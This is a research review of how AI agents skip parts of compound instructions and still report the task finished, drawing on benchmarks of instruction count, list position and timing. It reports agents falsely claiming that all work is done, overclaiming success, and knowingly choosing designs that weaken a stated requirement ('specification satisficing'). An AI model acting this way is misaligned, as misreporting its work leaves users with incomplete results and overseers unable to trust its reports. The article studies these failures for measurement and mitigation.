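# Dropped requirements in multi-part tasks that AI agents declare complete

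## What counts as a dropped requirement

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as editing files, running commands, filling in forms and sending messages. People often ask agents to do several things in one instruction. Sometimes an agent does part of the work, skips the rest and reports the task as finished. How often does this happen? Does the number of requirements, their position in the instruction or the length of the task predict which ones are skipped?

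Researchers use several terms for parts of this problem, including early termination, overclaiming, false reports and specification satisficing. These terms cover different cases, but readers can easily confuse a figure for one with a figure for another.

### The loop and the decision to stop

Most agents run in a simple loop. The model receives the user's instruction as text and responds with either a request to use a tool, such as one that opens a file or runs a test, or a plain message. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies its tools, memory, instructions and stopping rule. When the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where it repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting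 a tool. Anthropic's guide to its own agent software gives the example of an agent asked to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and then reports that they pass. The loop ends there because the report contains no tool request.

Nothing in the basic loop compares the work with the instruction. GitHub's *The agent loop*, a guide to the command-line version of its Copilot agent, calls the software "purely mechanical" and the model "the decision-maker for when to stop". It also says there are no hidden model calls for evaluation or completion checking. The loop ends when the model sends a message without a tool request, whether that message is a summary of finished work, a remark made halfway or, as Bolin points out, a question to the user.

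Some scaffolds use a more explicit signal. GitHub's software emits one event when the loop has ended and another, optional one when the model has marked the task as complete. In unattended use, if the loop ends without the completion signal, the software inserts a message telling the model to continue until the task is done, but the model still decides when that is. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. The model can end a run with a text reply or a call to a completion tool, and the software can end it after repeated failures to recover from an error or at a cap on the number of iterations. OpenDev also checks the agent's todo list for open items before it accepts a stop, but the list contains only what the agent wrote on it.

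### Definitions

A *requirement* is one separately checkable thing an instruction asks for. It can be an action, a property of the result, or a *prohibition* (a requirement not to do something). An instruction with two or more requirements is a *compound instruction*. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives a typical example: change files only in a certain folder, reproduce the bug before fixing it, and add a regression test before reporting completion.

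A *completion declaration* is the final message or submit action with which the agent presents the task as finished. A closing question to the user does not count as one.

A *dropped requirement* is a stated requirement that still applies when the agent stops, and that the agent has neither met nor reported to the user as unmet. The term covers work the agent left undone or set aside, not work it tried to do and got wrong. A requirement can stop applying because the user changes their mind or because it conflicts with another requirement. Where an instruction ranks two conflicting requirements, Zhu and colleagues count the pair as passed if the agent upholds the higher one, whatever happens to the lower. By that rule, an agent that sacrifices the lower one to uphold the higher has dropped nothing. A doubt that appears only in the model's intermediate reasoning does not count as a report to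 the user.

### An example with eight requirements

Suppose a developer who maintains a small data-import program gives a coding agent this list:

1. Rename the internal function `parse_row` to `parse_record`.
2. Update its callers in the three files that use it.
3. Add a `--strict` flag that stops the import at the first malformed line.
4. Keep the old file format working.
5. Write tests for the new flag.
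6. Update the documentation.
7. Change no public interface: existing public functions keep their names and arguments.
8. End with a list of the files you changed.

The agent renames the function and fixes the callers in two of the three files, but not in the third, a maintenance script that the test suite never runs. The agent also adds the flag, keeps the old format working, writes tests that pass and leaves the public functions alone. It does not open the documentation. Its last message says "Everything on the list is done and all tests pass" and does not list any files.

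The agent met items 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 and dropped items 2, 6 and 8. Item 7 is a prohibition, which the agent could satisfy by doing nothing. Item 8 is a *terminal requirement*, one that an agent can meet only at the end of the response or task.

This task can be scored in two ways. The *requirement-level rate* is the share of individual requirements met, here 5/8, or 62.5%. The *all-met rate* is the share of tasks in which the agent meets every requirement, and this task contributes 0 to it. The requirement-level rate depends on how finely the requirements are divided. If the three files in item 2 count separately, the agent met seven of ten requirements, and the same work scores 70%. The all-met result stays at 0, but the all-met rate treats a near miss and an empty result alike. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a run that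 failed two of 69 tests, and the whole task counted as failed.

The gap between the two scores is large. The ANCHOR benchmark has 2,836 requirements across 358 tasks, about eight per task, so the invented list above is a typical length. The best system that Zhu and colleagues measured, Claude Opus 4.8 in the Cline scaffold, met 70.1% of the requirements but passed every item on the checklist in only 19.0% of tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long office and professional tasks on a desktop computer, reports a similar gap. Its best configuration had a partial score of 54.8% and fully completed 20.6% of tasks. Some of the gap arises because an agent must meet every requirement to complete a task, and the chances of meeting each one multiply. Either score alone would be rather misleading, and neither shows whether the agent dropped a requirement or got it wrong.

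### Failures that look similar

If the agent had written a `--strict` flag that stopped at the second malformed line, item 3 would be unmet but not dropped, because the agent tried to meet it and made a mistake. Pass/fail checks usually don't distinguish failed attempts from dropped requirements. In an example from *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), a model that writes 48 words when the target is 50 scores about 0.96 on a scale for partial compliance but still fails the check. The share of unmet requirements in a benchmark is therefore at most an upper bound on the share that agents dropped.

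Misreading a requirement is harder to separate from dropping it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot agent that was told to put a block in the bowl of a mismatching colour and put it in the matching one. The agent acted on the instruction but misread it. An agent that takes "update the documentation" to mean the comments inside the code has also misread its instruction, item 6, but to the developer who opens an unchanged manual, the result looks the same as a drop.

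A run can also hit a limit on turns or money. Anthropic's software then returns an error and no final message, so the agent never declares the task complete. Studies that group these runs with false claims can mislead, as work on simulated household robots shows. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scored the state of the simulated room and the agent's closing report separately. Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, brought the room into the right state about equally often (40.4% and 39.9% of episodes), but Doubao also gave a correct report in 37.1% of episodes and InternVL in only 17.4%. InternVL tended to run out of steps without reporting anything, whereas GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to give reports that the state of the room did not support.

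Other benchmarks also distinguish runs in which the agent claims to be finished from runs in which it makes no such claim. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots by writing code, defines an overclaim as a claim of success on a failed attempt and counts attempts with no claim separately. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), where agents build whole software projects, separates "early termination" from runs in which the agent never calls the finish tool. It defines early termination as a finish call within 100 turns. This cut-off is crude because an agent may complete the project within 100 turns, or call the finish tool later with work still missing.

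Some agents stop early and say so. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) records a run in which the model qwen3.7-max received a multi-stage research task, worked for about 65 seconds, said it had completed the first stage, and stopped with the message "Ready for your next instruction." It had run no experiment and scored zero. The result is poor, but the user knows the task is unfinished. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines premature termination as stopping before the required end conditions hold, regardless of what the agent told the user, so its category includes stops the agent discloses as well as silent ones. *AgentHabit* (2026) does consider disclosure when a request's constraints cannot all hold, and distinguishes an agent that explains the conflict from one that silently changes the request.

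A requirement can count as dropped even when the agent partly discloses what it left undone. Suppose the agent in the example had written "I updated the callers in the two main modules." That is true, and a careful developer might work out that a third file remains. But item 2 still counts as dropped because the agent didn't say it was incomplete.

### Where a requirement can go missing

The finished work rarely shows why something is missing. The developer sees an outdated manual and an unfixed script, which could have been left that way for several quite different reasons. Nearly all the candidate explanations predict more drops when there are more requirements, so a rising count does little to distinguish them. Position and length are more useful for that.

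The requirement may have been in the model's input but missed on reading, so it never affected the plan or anything that followed. If this is the main cause, drops should increase with the number of requirements and the length of the instruction. They should also depend on an item's place in the list, but not on the length of the work that follows.

A model may also drop a requirement because it has too much else to handle. *Load* is the amount a model must handle at once, including the number of requirements, the length of the text, and any demanding task done alongside. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) added unrelated questions or arithmetic problems to the end of prompts with a formatting requirement. Compliance fell for nearly every combination of model and added task, although the requirement itself had not changed or moved. If load explains these drops, they should depend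 on the number and difficulty of the things a model has to handle. The requirement's position should matter little, and a long but easy task should cause fewer drops than a short, hard one.

A third possibility is that the agent postpones a requirement and never comes back to it. Mittal borrows psychologists' idea of prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at a later moment. A model has to follow a rule against commas at every word, but an instruction to finish with a certain phrase only once, after everything else. The risk of dropping a requirement should then depend on when it falls due, regardless of its place in the list. On this account, item 8 is the most likely to be dropped and item 7 the least, and the risk to item 8 should grow with the amount of work before it.

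An agent can also lose requirements when it hands part of a task to a second agent, called a subagent, which cannot follow a requirement that the handoff message omits. A single agent can lose them when its text grows too long and the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this. Wang, Bai and colleagues distinguish a constraint that is still in the model's input but no longer affects what it does from one that truncation has removed. Losses through messages and summaries should occur suddenly, at each handoff or summary, rather than gradually. Length matters only because longer tasks contain more handoffs and summaries, and a requirement's original position matters only if it affects what the writer of the message or summary copies.

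An agent may also consider a requirement and then give it up. Wang and Zhang call this specification satisficing when the agent raises an option that would meet the requirement but commits to one that does not, for reasons the task description does not support. In their example, the task asked for a method that repairs failed data fields "while preserving structured fields". The agent first proposed to touch only the failed fields, then chose a design that could overwrite the good ones, and noted in its reasoning that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". Wang and Zhang found that agents reinterpret the requirement, assume that some of the situations it covers will not arise, settle for a weaker version, or see a conflict with another requirement. This explanation implies that agents are more likely to drop awkward or conflicting requirements, wherever they appear.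 It also implies that the number of requirements matters mainly because each added one can conflict with the others (eight requirements make 28 pairs), and that length hardly matters.

Finally, the agent may fail to check its work, which doesn't create omissions but lets those from other causes survive to the end. *NL2Repo-Bench* hypothesizes that models convince themselves in their reasoning that they have verified the work when they have not. *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents spent under 7% of their budget on detecting and repairing their own errors. If missing checks are the main problem, the number of omissions that survive should grow roughly in proportion to the number of requirements and should not depend on the requirements' position. Longer tasks should make the problem worse only if agents check less as the work goes on. A sharper prediction is that agents will repair omissions that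 make a test fail but miss those that no test detects, such as a manual they never updated or a script that no test runs.

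## Experiments on the number of requirements

The number of requirements is the easiest of the three possible predictors to test. A researcher can keep the task fixed, add requirements one at a time and let a program check the answer. Nearly every such experiment finds that models complete fewer tasks in full as the number of requirements grows. But that would happen even if adding requirements made no difference to how a model handles each one.

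### What multiplication alone predicts

Suppose a model meets each requirement with probability p, independently of the others. It then meets all n requirements with probability p^n, which falls as n grows even though the model is no worse at any single requirement. A model that meets each requirement 95% of the time will meet all ten in about 60% of tasks (0.95^10), and one that meets each requirement 98% of the time will meet all twenty in about 67% (0.98^20).

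In practice, failures tend to cluster because some tasks are harder than others. If a model meets every requirement in the easy half of the tasks and 90% of requirements in the hard half, its requirement-level rate is still 95%. With ten requirements per task, it completes all of the easy tasks and about 35% (0.9^10) of the hard ones, or 67% overall, compared with 60% if all tasks were equally hard. If a model met either all of a task's requirements or none of them, it would complete 95% of tasks however many requirements each had. The ANCHOR results seem to show some clustering. The best system completed 19% of tasks, but with about eight requirements per task, it would have completed only about 6% (0.70^8) if failures were independent.

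Unequal difficulty among requirements has the opposite effect. If a model always meets nine requirements and meets the tenth half the time, the requirement-level rate is again 95%, but the all-met rate is 50%.

Testing whether long lists cause models to neglect requirements means comparing the requirement-level rate at different counts, with the same tasks and the same kinds of requirement. A falling all-met rate isn't enough evidence. If the requirement-level rate stays level, the all-met rate is falling only because a longer list offers more chances to fail. If the requirement-level rate also falls, the added requirements are making the others harder to meet, either because the model has too much to handle or because the requirements interfere with each other.

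### From one requirement to ten

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested models on 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post on how to sleep well. They attached between one and ten requirements to each task, such as a minimum length, an exact number of bullet points, no commas, or certain words to avoid. They combined only compatible requirements, and a program checked each one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are outdated, but the design is still useful.

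The table gives results for six of the models. Each of the two "predicted" columns is the average rate to its left raised to the tenth power.

| Model | Requirement met when given alone | Predicted all-met rate at ten | Requirement met among ten | Predicted all-met rate at ten | Measured all-met rate at ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 54% | 85% | 20% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 60% | 93% | 48% | 48% |
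| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96% | 66% | 92% | 43% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 60% | 92% | 43% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 14% | 72% | 4% | 2% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 100% | 98% | 82% | 78% |

Predictions from the "alone" rates are much too high. Harada and colleagues predicted how often all ten requirements would be met by multiplying the separate rates for each type of requirement. The predictions were off by 34 percentage points on average with rates measured alone, and by 2 with rates measured among ten. Treating failures as independent was therefore a good approximation here, and the requirement-level rate did fall as the list grew. GPT-4o's rate fell from 94% to 85%, which over ten requirements reduces the share of tasks completed from about half to a fifth.

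Models that reason before they answer did better, so the decline doesn't look like a fixed limit. DeepSeek-R1 completed 38% of the ten-requirement tasks, while its non-reasoning relative, DeepSeek-V3, completed 19%. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased the rate at which it met every requirement from 53% to 78%. In one published reasoning trace, DeepSeek-R1 goes through the requirements one by one and plans how to meet each.

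The requirement-level rate does not always fall as requirements are added. In a second set of tasks, Harada and colleagues gave models 500 small Python problems with one to six style rules, such as a docstring for every function and no line over 79 characters. GPT-4o followed each rule about as often when given six (94%) as when given one (93%). Its all-met rate still fell from 93% to 68%, close to the 69% obtained by multiplying six rates of 94%.

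Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse on the same problems. It followed 80% of the rules when there were six. If it had followed each rule independently at that rate, it would have met all six in 26% of programs (0.80^6), but the measured rate was 1%. The cause was a single rule, which limited lines to 79 characters. Claude followed it in 97% of programs when it was the only rule and in 2% when there were five others. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 99% to 20%. This may be because the other rules called for a licence notice and docstrings, which add lines of prose to the file. Claude followed the other rules fairly well, so an average would have hidden which rule failed. The programs passed their functional tests at about the same rate as rules were added, so those tests alone would not have revealed the failures.

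Many benchmarks use a language model instead of a program to judge whether an answer meets its requirements, which can hide much of the decline as requirements are added. With five requirements, a program found that 57.4% of answers met all of them, while GPT-4o as judge passed 81.5%. With ten, the figures were 21.3% and 65.7%. The pass rate thus fell by 36 points when measured by the program, but by only 16 when measured by GPT-4o. The judge has to keep track of the same long list as the model that wrote the answer, and it apparently misses requirements for similar reasons.

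### Too much to handle, or requirements in each other's way?

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, use the term "soft conflicts" for pairs of requirements that don't contradict each other but are awkward to combine, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating any word. They attached ten requirements to each of 538 questions, then removed some at random to get lists of eight, six, four and two. All five models they tested met a smaller share of requirements as the lists grew. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of them, fell from 88% with two requirements to 66% with ten, and Mixtral 8x7B, the weakest, fell from 56% to 39%.

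To test whether soft conflicts were responsible for the decline, Elder and colleagues gave the model each pair of requirements in a list on its own and counted the answers that missed at least one of the two. They then divided the list's total by the number of requirements in it. This conflict score averaged 0.24 for lists of two and 2.03 for lists of ten, and they conclude that growing conflict explains part of the decline.

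That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the score grows with the number of pairs each requirement belongs to, which is one in a list of two and nine in a list of ten. Divided by that number, the score is nearly the same for two requirements (0.24) as for ten (0.23), so the average pair is no more troublesome in a long list. A score of 0.23 can also occur without any conflict. A model that meets each requirement 88% of the time, as Llama did with two, will miss at least one of a pair in about 23% of answers even if the two never interfere. Conflict may well matter, but the score can't separate it from the ordinary difficulty of meeting each requirement.

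A cleaner test uses requirements that cannot interfere with one another. Kutomanov (2026) argues in *Instruction Capacity* that no earlier test does this. When every requirement applies to the same essay, each new one narrows the range of answers that satisfy the others, so the task gets harder as the list grows. On this view, nobody can tell how much of the collapse in compliance with the 79-character rule was due to the model and how much to the combination of rules.

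His alternative is a deliberately meaningless exercise, in which every requirement is a rule for replacing one word with another. It works as follows:

1. The vocabulary consists of 2,220 short English nouns. Each is a single token, the unit of text a model reads and writes, so no word can come out half-replaced.
2. A program draws pairs of words at random and turns them into rules such as "lake -> stone". No word appears in two rules, so one replacement can never trigger another.
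3. The program makes a text by shuffling the words to be replaced together with other words that should stay as they are. Every word occurs equally often, and the text has no punctuation or meaning.
4. The model receives the rules and the text, and must return the text with every replacement made and nothing else changed.
5. A program works out the correct answer and compares it with the model's, line by line. Each place where a replacement belongs counts as one trial, with success or failure as the only outcomes.

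In one published example, the request contains a 20-word text made up of four distinct words, and asks the model to replace "james" with "hang" and "reign" with "steal". Each of these two words occurs five times in the text, so the request yields ten trials. If the model skips a word in the middle of a line, the positions this puts out of alignment count as failures, but the comparison restarts on the next line.

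The rules are much alike, so the number of rules measures the load. The experimenter can add rules without changing the kind of work, and can vary the length of the text separately. A statistical model estimates how the chance of a correct replacement depends on the number of rules, the length of the text and a few other factors. Kutomanov uses it to find the number of rules at which that chance is 95%, and calls this number the instruction capacity. For GPT-4o mini, measured over 2,958 requests and 642,430 trials, the capacity was about 37 to 38 rules. It fell to about 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

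The 95% success rate is for a single replacement. If each of 37 rules applied just once and failures were independent, the model would get everything right in only 0.95^37, or about 15%, of cases. GPT-4o mini is also a small model from 2024, so its capacity is weak evidence about the models people use now. The useful result is that the success rate fell as the number of rules grew, even though the rules were unrelated. Conflict between requirements therefore can't be the whole explanation for the decline, at least for this model.

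### Models of 2026

Newer models do better but show the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Mariya Vasileva tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, on short texts with one to twelve requirements drawn from 36 types. As in Harada's experiment, a program checked all the requirements. Averaged over all the models, the requirement-level rate was about 72% with one requirement and fell by roughly 8% of its previous value with each added requirement. With eight requirements, the rate was 40.7%, and only 5.7% of answers met all eight.

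Those rates are low partly because many of the requirements are puzzles, such as writing a sentence that correctly states its own word count. Formatting errors also contributed to some of the lowest scores. Models had to put their answer between two markers, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often didn't. The program then scored the whole response, which could include the model's working.

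Models differed widely in how well they handled longer lists. GPT-5.5's all-met rate first fell below 50% at seven requirements, later than any other model's. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below 50% at six, and twelve of the fifteen models did so at three or fewer. Claude's requirement-level rate fell by only about 2% of its value with each added requirement, so its trouble with long lists must have arisen mostly because each added requirement was another chance to fail.

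Vasileva also measured whether failures coincide, using a correlation that is 0 for unrelated failures and 1 for failures that always occur together. The average over 601 pairs of requirement types was 0.067. The few strongly linked pairs mostly depended on the same feature of the text. For example, a model that writes the wrong number of sentences will fail every requirement that depends on that number. The low average correlation agrees with Harada's finding that multiplication predicts the all-met rate well. Multiplying the averages gives a much lower rate (0.407^8, or less than 0.1%) than the measured 5.7% because the averages mix strong and weak models. A couple of strong models are enough to raise the measured rate, just as easy tasks do in the earlier example.

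Her fitted curve declines smoothly. Each additional requirement, starting with the first, removes about 31% of the remaining full successes. She calls the collapse a phase transition, but that term suggests a sudden break, which the curve does not show. A limit of "five or six requirements" depends on the success rate chosen as the cutoff and on how hard the requirements are.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested many more rules, up to 160. Each model wrote short essays under five fixed rules (a word-count range, a set number of paragraphs, a prescribed first word, a prescribed closing sentence and no exclamation marks), plus a growing number of words to include or avoid. A program checked 160 essays per model at each rule count. The table shows the share of essays that followed every rule.

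| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 rules | 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

Having more rules to break can't by itself account for this collapse. If Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably in long lists as in the list of ten, it would have written a perfect essay in about 88% of cases with 20 rules, 77% with 40 and 60% with 80. These estimates are probably too low, since all the added rules were simple ones about single words. Eliav notes that the collapse by 80 rules also appears when he counts only the five rules that never changed.

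This doesn't mean that the models overlooked those five rules. An essay with a word limit is harder to write when it must also include dozens of prescribed words, so the number of rules and the conflict between them could both have contributed. Gemini 3.5 Flash also failed in a different way. When 40 or more rules were written as prose or as a table, it often returned no essay, only what looks like the end of its own rule-checking. A user would notice a missing essay at once, unlike a single omitted rule.

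### Hundreds of keywords

Unlike the experiments so far, *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) separates requirements that the model ignored from those it tried to meet and got wrong. In its benchmark, IFScale, a model writes a business report that has to contain between 10 and 500 exact words taken from company filings. If one of those words is "accountability", a report that contains "accountable" instead has a modification error, while a report that contains no form of the word has an omission.

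They tested 20 models from seven providers, five times at each length. The best one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68% of the words when there were 500. The models declined in three different ways:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more, then fell off and became less consistent from run to run.
- GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost ground at a steady rate over the whole range.
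- GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped steeply at once and levelled out at 7% to 15%.

These rates are per requirement, so they can be high even when most reports miss at least one requirement. If a model has an independent 99% chance of including each of 100 required words, it will include all of them in only about 37% of its reports.

As the lists grew, most models came to make far more omissions than modifications. At 500 words, Llama 4 Scout made almost 35 omissions for each modification. Reasoning models kept a more even balance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of omissions fell. At intermediate lengths, models were also more likely to miss words late in the list than early ones. Most errors in the longest lists were therefore closer to dropping a requirement than to trying to meet it and failing.

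Still, a model could omit a word here without losing track of it. When given 500 words to include, o3 wrote reports of only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word would have had to come from the list to fit them all. It left much of the list unused when it could have met more of the requirements by writing more, which is perhaps the study's most relevant detail for a question about agents that stop too soon. The scores also leave out some poor answers, because Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked again whenever a model refused, returned a bare list of words, or wrote something that a second model found incoherent.

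The scores are out of date. Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI systems, reran the test with newer models about a year later. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports an improvement of about tenfold. This result needs some caution because it is a vendor's own measurement of one narrow skill, but it undercuts the popular rule of thumb that models can follow no more than 150 to 200 instructions.

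The IFScale result is consistent with Eliav's scores of zero at 80 rules. He counted only perfect answers, while IFScale gives credit for each required word. His essays also had length limits, which made extra words harder to fit. A model can get much better at including required words and still rarely produce an answer with nothing missing.

### From test prompts to agents' instructions

These tests include requirements that people rarely give agents, such as writing an essay without commas. Nearly all of them also use a single response without tools, so the model can't reopen the instruction halfway through, run a check or return to something it skipped. It also has no long stretch of work in which to forget the instruction. Many requirements in agent tasks are separate actions that don't interfere with each other. Updating a manual doesn't make it harder to rename a function, whereas a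 word limit makes it harder to include 75 given words. A number such as "six requirements" or "80 rules" therefore doesn't carry over to agents, whose limit could be higher or lower.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is one of two studies that used more realistic requirements. It collected 60 that developers might plausibly care about and that three annotators had picked as important, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Performance dropped by up to 19% as the prompt specified more of them. The effect therefore also occurs outside word puzzles, although the models in this study are also from 2024 and early 2025.

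Yang and colleagues also tested whether models met requirements that the prompt left out. In 41.1% of cases, the model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. For instance, models often begin with a summary even when no one asks for one. This complicates all the counts above, because a model may meet some listed requirements by default rather than by following the prompt. Models were much less likely to meet conditional requirements, such as a warning about the weather where it matters, without being told. The number of requirements that go against the model's default behavior may be the more relevant count.

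*AGENTIF* (2025) comes closest to the instructions agents actually receive. Its instructions come from real agent applications and average 1,723 words and about 11.9 constraints, including rules about tools and rules that apply only under certain conditions. Models rarely followed very long instructions perfectly, and according to Kutomanov's review, even the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of all the instructions.

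A model that independently meets each of twelve constraints 90% of the time would meet all of them about 28% of the time (0.9^12). A result just under 30% with about twelve constraints could therefore occur even if adding constraints doesn't make each one harder to meet. *AGENTIF* can't show whether it does, because no experimenter varied the number of constraints in each instruction, and applications with more rules usually also have longer prompts and harder tasks.

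## Experiments on position, type and wording

Models leave more requirements unmet when a list is long. Experiments disagree on whether they most often miss requirements near the end of the list, in the middle or elsewhere, partly because the experiments used lists of very different lengths and partly because models differ. The kind of requirement and the phrasing of the request also affect which ones are missed.

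### Early or late in the list

Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested for an effect of position in IFScale, where a model writes a report that must include up to 500 given words. They divided the error rate in the last third of each list by the error rate in the first third, so a ratio of 2 means a model missed late words twice as often as early ones. They report that the ratio is near 1 for short lists, peaks at around 150 to 200 words, and falls back to between 1.0 and 1.5 for most models beyond 300 words.

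The results for individual models are less consistent. With 100 words, seven of the 23 model configurations had a ratio below 1, meaning they missed early words more often. But the best models made too few errors for the ratio to mean much. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about eight words across five reports, so its ratio of 0.17 depends on where those eight were. With 250 words, 21 configurations had a ratio above 1, and with 500 words all 23 did.

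The levelling out in very long lists is partly an artefact of the ratio. Claude 3.5 Haiku missed 91.5% of the words in lists of 500. Even if it had missed every word in the last two thirds, it would still have missed about 75% of the first third, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.34. Gemini 2.5 Pro still included 69% of the words at that length, which left more room for a difference, and its ratio rose slightly, from 1.67 with 250 words to 1.78 with 500. The preference for early words seems to persist in long lists, though weak models miss most words throughout the list.

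The effect is also moderate in absolute terms. Gemini missed roughly 11% of early words and 19% of late ones in lists of 250, assuming its error rate in the middle third was halfway between those in the first and last thirds. The same pattern would appear if the model worked down the list as it wrote and finished the report before reaching the bottom, so the pattern doesn't prove that the model overlooked the late words.

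In other experiments, the direction of the effect depended on the model. Kutomanov reviews one by Li and colleagues, who gave models 3 to 20 words to include and repeated each set in different orders. Position mattered for every model. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 included the early words more often, but the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 included the late ones more often.

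Elder and colleagues found no consistent effect of position in lists of up to ten formatting requirements. They shuffled each list, so hard requirements were not always in the same place. They give no figures, and "no consistent effect across models" could mean that position hardly matters or that it matters in opposite directions for different models, as Li and colleagues found. Either way, someone who writes a list of eight items can't predict from position alone which one a model will drop. IFScale is consistent with this, since it shows a clear preference for early items only in lists far longer than most people write.

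Order can also matter because some requirements are harder than others. In *Order Matters* (2025), which Kutomanov also reviews, Zeng and colleagues rearranged the constraints within an instruction and found that models of different designs and sizes did best when the hard ones came first. This may be because early positions get more attention, which would help hard requirements more than easy ones the model would have met anyway. It may also be because a model that deals with the hard requirement first can fit the easy ones around it. The result supports putting hard requirements first, but it doesn't show that an early requirement is less likely to be dropped than a late one of equal difficulty.

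A list can also go in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, or in the user's message. Eliav compared the two in tests with up to 160 rules. According to Kutomanov, the choice mattered at least as much as the format of the list, though the better position varied by model, and the number of rules mattered more than either.

### Why "lost in the middle" does not settle the matter

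A well-known result suggests that models might drop the middle items. In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Liu and colleagues gave models a long input and asked for one piece of information from it, such as an answer in one of many documents. Models were most accurate when the information was at the beginning or end of the input, and noticeably less accurate when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5 did worse with the right document in the middle than with no documents, where it had to rely on memory and got 56.1% of the questions right.

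That task is quite different from following a list, because the model needs only one item, which the question specifies, and everything else is a distraction. In a compound instruction every item applies, so the model has nothing to search for, and a list of eight items is short. Even after finding a requirement, a model can fail to carry it out, as in Mittal's experiment. When Elder and colleagues tested the effect of position directly, middle requirements generally did no worse than the first or last.

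The result is more relevant when requirements are scattered through a long document or conversation, where the model does have to find them.

### Early or late in the answer

Kutomanov's word-replacement test measured how GPT-4o mini's accuracy depends on where in the answer it must act on a requirement, rather than where the requirement appears in the instruction. In texts of up to 40 words, the model made every replacement correctly. In longer texts, its accuracy held steady for the first part of the answer and then fell. Well into the decline, each doubling of a word's position divided the odds of a correct replacement by about 14, so odds of 1,000 to 1 at one point would fall to about 70 to 1 twice as far into the answer.

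LongGenBench, another test in Kutomanov's review, used more natural text. A model had to write something like a diary with an entry for every day or week of a year, and the prompt required certain facts in certain entries, such as a wife's birthday on June 29. Every prompt had seven of these requirements. Compliance dropped noticeably after about 4,000 tokens and continued to fall towards 16,000. In answers meant to be 16,000 tokens long, Qwen2-72B met only 24% of the requirements tied to particular places in the text.

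Some of those failures probably happened because the model stopped early and never wrote the entries that were supposed to include a birthday. Qwen2-72B wrote 94% of the entries in the shorter version but only 66% when the task called for 32,000 tokens. These are old models, and none of them could use tools or reread their work. Still, the results suggest that the distance between an instruction and the point where the model must act on it deserves at least as much attention as the order of the list.

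### Endings and prohibitions

If that distance matters, models should most often miss requirements that must be met at the end of a response. Mittal tested this on o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B with over 8,000 prompts in all. In the main experiment, each prompt combined a short writing task, one formatting requirement and some extra work: a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, arithmetic problems or an article to summarize. Without the extra work, the models met the requirement in 86% to 89% of responses. Mittal's summary reports that the extra work reduced this rate by 2% to 21%, but the published averages for each model and task show drops of 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points.

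The table shows how compliance changed, in percentage points, when the extra work was a single arithmetic problem.

| Requirement | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with a given phrase | -17 | -50 | -17 |
| Answer in JSON, a structured data format | +6 | -17 | -50 |
| Use an exact number of bullet points | -12 | -44 | -11 |
| Write only in capital letters | -17 | -17 | -22 |
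| Use no commas | 0 | -11 | 0 |
| Avoid certain words | 0 | 0 | +6 |

Mittal concludes that compliance falls most, by up to 50 points, for requirements that must be carried out at the end, and that it hardly falls for prohibitions because a model has constant occasions to apply them.

The evidence for this is thin. Each type of requirement had only six prompts, and Mittal used the same six in all three runs, so a single prompt that failed every time would account for a loss of 17 points. The 50-point loss on a required ending occurred in only one model. In the other two, the ending did no worse than the rule about capital letters. That rule applies to every letter, so it should have been safe if constant use protected a rule. Mittal also counts JSON and bullet points as terminal requirements in the discussion, although the study lists them under other types.

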